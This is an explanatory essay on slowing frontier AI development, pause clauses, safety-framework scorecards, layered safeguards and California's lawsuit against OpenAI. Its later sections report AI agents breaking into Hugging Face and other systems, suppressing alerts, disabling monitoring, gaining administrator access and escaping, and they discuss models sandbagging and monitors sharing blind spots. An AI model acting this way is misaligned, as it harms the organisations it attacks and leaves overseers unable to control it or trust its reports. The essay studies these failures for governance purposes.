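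These figures are upper limits because Anthropic's researchers can still prepare the next run, improve existing models and test new methods while pretraining is delayed, so they may recover some of the time. Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organizations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. None of the pauses with a known length is nearly as long as the four months that the company with a six-month lead spent on safety research in the earlier example.

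### Others who can stop a model

A developer's board can sometimes overrule its executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a release, or that it be halted. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. The report calls this limited evidence that the oversight works.

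The American government has also stopped a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Officials can therefore act quickly when they want to, without a pause clause or a new AI law.

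Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails. thezvi is unsure whether the case has merit and thinks the attorney general conflates several complaints. A judge would also be a poor substitute for a regulator, since courts usually act after someone has complained of harm.

### Why the companies want a collective rule

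Competitors can't simply agree to slow down, because antitrust law restricts deals between companies that limit what they sell. At the end of September, thezvi suggested an informal way around this. Since Claude Opus 5.5 was then ahead, Anthropic could hold back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or someone else plausibly caught up. He asked that this not be announced, because of the legal risk.

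Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. Google had begun rolling out its Gemini 4 models by then, so Anthropic could have argued that a competitor had caught up. Because the arrangement was unspoken, each company could decide for itself when the other had broken it.

In late July, more than 1,000 staff from the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier" calls for government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. Those tools could take years to build, and the letter leaves open when anyone should use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of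 capability. It suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although in *AI 2040* the international deal comes first.

OpenAI's leaders moved toward a similar position. Pachocki, its chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers, but that some of them might refuse.

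### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his concern: AI was beginning to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of this kind could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, he wrote, if developers used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

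- Each leading developer gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
- Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

The steps build on one another, as the payoff example requires. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification, and common standards could set the trigger. But Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and the embedded evaluators at OpenAI do not yet have the access that Altman promised.

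Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips and make American models harder to steal or copy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he also proposed a deal under which both countries would ban dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons, test models before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The restrictions could undermine the deal, since China may see it as a way to preserve an American lead. The institute would ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement on pace.

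Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Two days later Altman explained that pacing did not mean stopping. He wrote that progress should be slower than it could be and that companies should first do what they could on their own, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

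### Five principles for a law

Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined a law for the United States. It would require:

- risk assessments that cover internal training and use as well as public release;
- tests by government agencies or licensed third parties;
- embedded evaluators in every leading company;
- a waiting period before a new model can help to improve later ones;
- a power to block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

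The last of these is a pause clause that a developer could not rewrite. Unlike the clauses in the companies' own frameworks, it would apply to every leading American developer at once, regardless of what competitors abroad are doing. Its effect would depend on where Congress or a regulator set the limits. Amodei calls his text an early outline.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. InfoCom reports that he also argues voluntary promises are too fragile, because one company that backs out can endanger the public. He welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, but had the same concern about it.

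### How a waiting period would slow the loop

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with safety work exempt, and may lengthen it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

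The wait matters most when the loop is fast. In the earlier example of runaway self-improvement, each generation took half as long as the one before. If each model had to wait 90 days before working on its successor, there could be at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's trial could show whether the rule is practical, but it would hardly slow a fast loop.

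At today's pace, even the longer wait would set research back only a little. Suppose that, compared with working without AI, a company's old model makes research 1.7 times as fast and its new model would make it twice as fast. Over 90 days, staff using the old model do 153 days' worth of research instead of 180. With the new model, they can make up the difference in about two weeks. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they fall 747 days' worth of research behind and need about 75 days to catch up. The rule therefore delays developers most when a new model is a large and possibly dangerous improvement.

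The exemption would also narrow the gap between safety and capability research, because safety researchers would have the best model during the wait and capability researchers wouldn't. But the boundary will be hard to police, because the two kinds of research overlap so much that staff could label a lot of the work as either. Embedded evaluators would need records of what people used the new model for. The rule also doesn't protect against a dangerous jump in capabilities within a single training run.

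### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, and said these could rise as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and thinks every leading developer should say the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

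OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a shared trigger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A perplexity of eight means the prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. A developer can calculate perplexity during training, before anyone gives the model dangerous tasks.

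Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay sets no initial limit, names no verifier, and specifies neither a penalty for companies that break the rules nor a role for governments. The Future of Life Institute had found much the same gaps in July.

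OpenAI's earlier proposal for legislation, from June, had a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it went into far more detail about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or who would do the assessing. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. This body might eventually fill some of these gaps.

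### The case against slowing down

According to Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered Amodei's September essay by telling developers to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down in 2026 without a law, which gives him some support, but they chose short pauses and judged the results themselves. His warning about a cartel is stronger, because companies that agree on standards might choose ones that smaller rivals can't afford. The French founder Brivael Le Pogam made this complaint about the November essay, and also objected that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulator honest. A law made in public would reduce the danger of a cartel, though large companies would still lobby over the details.

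President Trump objects that the United States could lose to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, and he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. His adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology, and that he would stop if he believed nobody could build it safely.

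He answers the point about China by asking Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and to cut off remote access to American data centres. These measures would give American companies more time, but the size of their current lead is disputed. Freedom Bunker cites one index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. A single index is weak evidence, and a company can be close on average while trailing by months on the hardest tasks. But if the gap is that small, American developers could lose much of their lead during a 90-day wait that applied only to them.

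Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a chilly response from the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### The critics who want more

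Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that AI safety experts expect Amodei's law would still allow the most dangerous advances. A developer could follow all five principles and still build a superintelligence, as long as it waited between generations and satisfied its examiners.

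thezvi supports the principles but asks what would give them teeth. Leading companies already test their models and hire outside testers, so a law that merely required this would change little. A company determined to game a risk report could probably do so, and he cites Anthropic's separate compliance document for California as a warning.

thezvi also wants Amodei to say more clearly whether he would support a full pause that everyone joined. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would matter much less if they stopped too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would still count against a pause that everyone joined. Until he answers, other developers can't tell whether Anthropic would stop if they stopped.

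## How to judge whether a plan is adequate

Two published scorecards are a starting point for judging whether a developer's plan would keep people safe. Both rank Anthropic first and give the industry as a whole poor marks.

### Sixty-five criteria for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, including aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they quote the framework and explain their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

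| Area | What earns marks | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding dangers and explaining how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Saying how much risk is acceptable, and turning this into measurable limits | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specifying safeguards in advance and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
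| Risk governance | Saying who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| All areas | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring company on every criterion. This combined score is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but it still falls short of full marks by nearly half.

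The frameworks were weakest in three areas. Most companies scored close to zero for looking for previously unidentified dangers, because they work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattack. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

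Independent oversight was also scarce. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced their frameworks, so their individual scores are out of date.

### Seven reviewers and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index relied on seven expert reviewers, who graded nine companies, including the four with no published framework. The reviewers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, chose their own weights and gave each domain a grade from A to F. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

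| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | C- | F | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) |

These are the grades in the index's summary table. A letter grade can be misleading when the score is near a boundary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same overall grade, but OpenAI scored 0.27 higher and was only 0.02 short of a C+.

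The "existential safety" grade covers a company's strategy for preventing a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, its monitoring and control of its own models, and its support for safety research. No company got better than a D+. Panelists acknowledged some constructive attempts, such as OpenAI's call for institutions to govern AI, but judged them "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's two grades suggest a company can write a fairly good framework without having a convincing way to control the systems it expects to build.

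The agreement between the two scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use much the same criteria. The institute's four indicators have the same names as the four areas that Stelling and colleagues scored. The scorecards also differ in strictness, since Anthropic's framework earned 34% on one and a B- on the other, though the company had rewritten it in between. The ranking of companies is probably more informative than their marks.

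### Do standards from aviation fit AI?

A developer could object that the 18% score is low because it measures plans against the wrong standard. Aviation regulators can demand numerical limits on failure because engineers understand the parts of an aircraft and have records of millions of flights. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and they don't understand their models nearly as well. If a regulator insists on a number, a company may invent one.

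Testing can't easily establish that a model's failure rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and has to repeat them for each new model. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores for safety plans may be natural in a field this young.

They reply that the differences between AI and aviation are reasons to plan more carefully. Older industries became safer by learning from accidents. AI developers may not get that chance if an accident is irreversible, if capabilities improve faster than safeguards, or if a model hides what it can do. Companies therefore have to specify more of their safeguards before the danger appears.

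The scores also show that missing science explains only some of the gaps. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, so the objection is reasonable there. In governance they score 75%, while the median is 20%. Developers can appoint a risk officer, hire an internal auditor or say who can veto a release without any new science.

A useful limit can be a qualitative condition instead of a probability. Stelling and colleagues would accept such a condition if someone could check whether the company had met it. An explicit limit also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company relaxes it.

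### Why a plan with good marks can still fail

Scores are useful for comparing documents. If one company has made a commitment, its rivals will find it harder to call it impractical. Regular editions also show trends. In the institute's index, Meta rose from D to D+ between the winter and summer editions, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F.

But Stelling and colleagues mostly scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could gain marks for appointing a risk officer even if everyone ignored that officer. A company could also behave better than its document requires, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August 2026. And a commitment may not last. Anthropic had the best score in December 2025 and dropped its general promise to pause two months later.

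Averaging the scores for a plan's parts lets good scores on some parts make up for a missing one. Suppose a plan has five steps, from detecting a danger to stopping the model, and each has an 80% chance of working. The average is 80%, but if all five steps must work and their failures are unrelated, the plan has only a 33% chance of succeeding (0.8⁵).

Four questions separate what a single score mixes together:

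- Is the plan specific enough that someone could show the developer had broken it?
- Does the developer follow it?
- Would it prevent the harm if the developer followed it?
- Would it still help if one of its assumptions turned out to be false?

### OpenAI's framework under the four tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework passes the first test in some places. It requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI announced the date Astra reached it. But because the framework doesn't define the Critical standard that safeguards must meet, an outsider can't show that OpenAI resumed work too early.

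A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's safety framework points to a similar weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which California law had made binding, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. According to a later version of the story, OpenAI said it had complied with the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. If OpenAI is right about the wording, the framework was not specific enough to settle the dispute.

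OpenAI's cautious rating of Astra is some evidence that the company follows the framework. But until the Critical standard is defined, nobody can say whether OpenAI fully obeyed the rule on halting. None of its four outside assessors is checking compliance either, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest evidence on the third test. OpenAI's framework did not clearly cover unreleased models undergoing evaluation, so the breach could have happened even if OpenAI had followed every rule. The staged reviews OpenAI announced in November cover such evaluations, but it adopted them outside the framework. The framework works better against the danger it was mainly built for, a customer who asks a finished model for help with an attack.

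To apply the fourth test, a reader can list the plan's main assumptions and ask what protection would remain if each were false. For example, OpenAI assumes that its tests reveal what a model can do. Its framework has a sensible fallback for models that underperform on purpose, but the fallback doesn't help if nobody notices the underperformance.

OpenAI also relies more and more on monitoring. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a complaint by California's attorney general, described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He adds that a month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If monitoring fails, OpenAI has to depend on isolation during research and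 on the model's good behaviour once people use it for real work.

The framework also assumes that OpenAI's leaders will take a warning seriously. They can overrule their safety advisers, which leaves the board as the last safeguard. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power. It may be the framework's most serious weakness on the fourth test, because better evaluations and monitors are of little use if the leaders decide to go ahead anyway.

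### Four layers with one shared weakness

Developers answer many of these worries with defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards. Whether it works depends more on whether the layers fail for the same reasons than on how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer protects a model with refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and access limits, and that each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, an attacker gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴).

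Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that defeats every layer at once. The total chance of failure rises to about 2% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001), roughly 200 times as high. A thief who copied the weights could cause such a failure by training away the refusals and running the model without the other three protections. If the model is misaligned, the layers might fail together because every monitor is a copy of the same AI and misses the same tricks.

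A fifth layer of the same kind would hardly help, because the 2% chance of a shared failure would remain. Halving that chance would halve the total. In this example, the developer should therefore spend money on protecting the weights before buying another classifier.

Testing the layers one at a time could easily miss the problem, because the shared event raises each layer's failure rate only from 10% to about 12%. Testers would learn more by attacking the whole system. With a shared failure rate of 2%, 150 independent attacks have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If the layers were independent, the chance would be about 1.5%. But the attacks must include the shared weakness, so testers who don't consider stolen weights won't discover that theft defeats every layer.

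Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a case in which a second layer of protection worked. On 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. The engineers were a useful backup because they could act without the switch, but that delay could be far too long if a model were attacking someone else's computers.

### A standards body run by the companies

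The second and third tests require access to a developer's records, so the public cannot apply them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

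*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modeling the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The plan is weaker than this comparison suggests. FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, but a developer that disliked the new authority's rules could apparently stay out.

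Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a partnership with the government. According to The Information's account, relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

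According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. This could help with the first two tests, because common definitions would make promises easier to compare and accredited auditors could check whether companies keep them. The founders haven't decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing.

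The main weakness is that the first companies to face the rules would also write them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, raised a related concern when he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation, Fladgate reports.

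The names under discussion also show how few people are both expert and independent. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which already evaluates models for the companies involved. The organizers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

### The auditors promised in the White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a single page long and voluntary, and the president himself described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

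- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The outside auditor would examine whether controls, monitoring and detection work. That goes further than checking whether a company has followed its own document, and comes close to the third test. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method or auditor. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. One company's auditor might therefore spend months trying to break its safeguards, while another's might read a few reports.

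The calculation for layered safeguards also applies to the four layers of oversight, which all depend on what the company records. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor or board committee that relied on monitoring reports would have had nothing to read. Auditors could reduce this shared weakness by asking for raw logs and looking for activity that produces no reports, such as unmonitored tests.

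OpenAI has begun to carry out the third layer. According to ITPro, the company says its agreements with the four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. The assessors' assignments are narrow, so they could find serious faults without judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate as a whole.

### California's case against OpenAI

A court can demand evidence that a company would prefer not to share. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

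IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes California's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. According to the complaint, agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

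Bonta also alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He pointed to its technical report, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

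A judge hearing the case would apply parts of two tests. The judge would compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct to decide whether it misled people. Deciding whether the testing was a nuisance would also require considering whether the precautions were good enough, whatever OpenAI had promised. The ruling would not cover whether OpenAI's whole safety plan is adequate, and even these narrower questions might take years of expert argument.

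The fines may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both OpenAI entities named in the suit committed eighty violations each, one per incident, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit also seeks an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, which would be the most important remedy for safety.

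If courts punish disclosure more reliably than they punish carelessness, developers have a reason to stop looking for incidents. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported the more than eighty losses of control that Bonta cites against it. Nobody has separately confirmed that each was a cyberattack. A company that looked less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report.

Australia is considering a way to reduce this problem. After an OpenAI agent entered a government health website, Australian officials recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. On 10 November, the government announced a regulator that would enforce independent evaluations and fast incident reporting, with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government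 has not yet published a draft law or said which companies the rules would cover.
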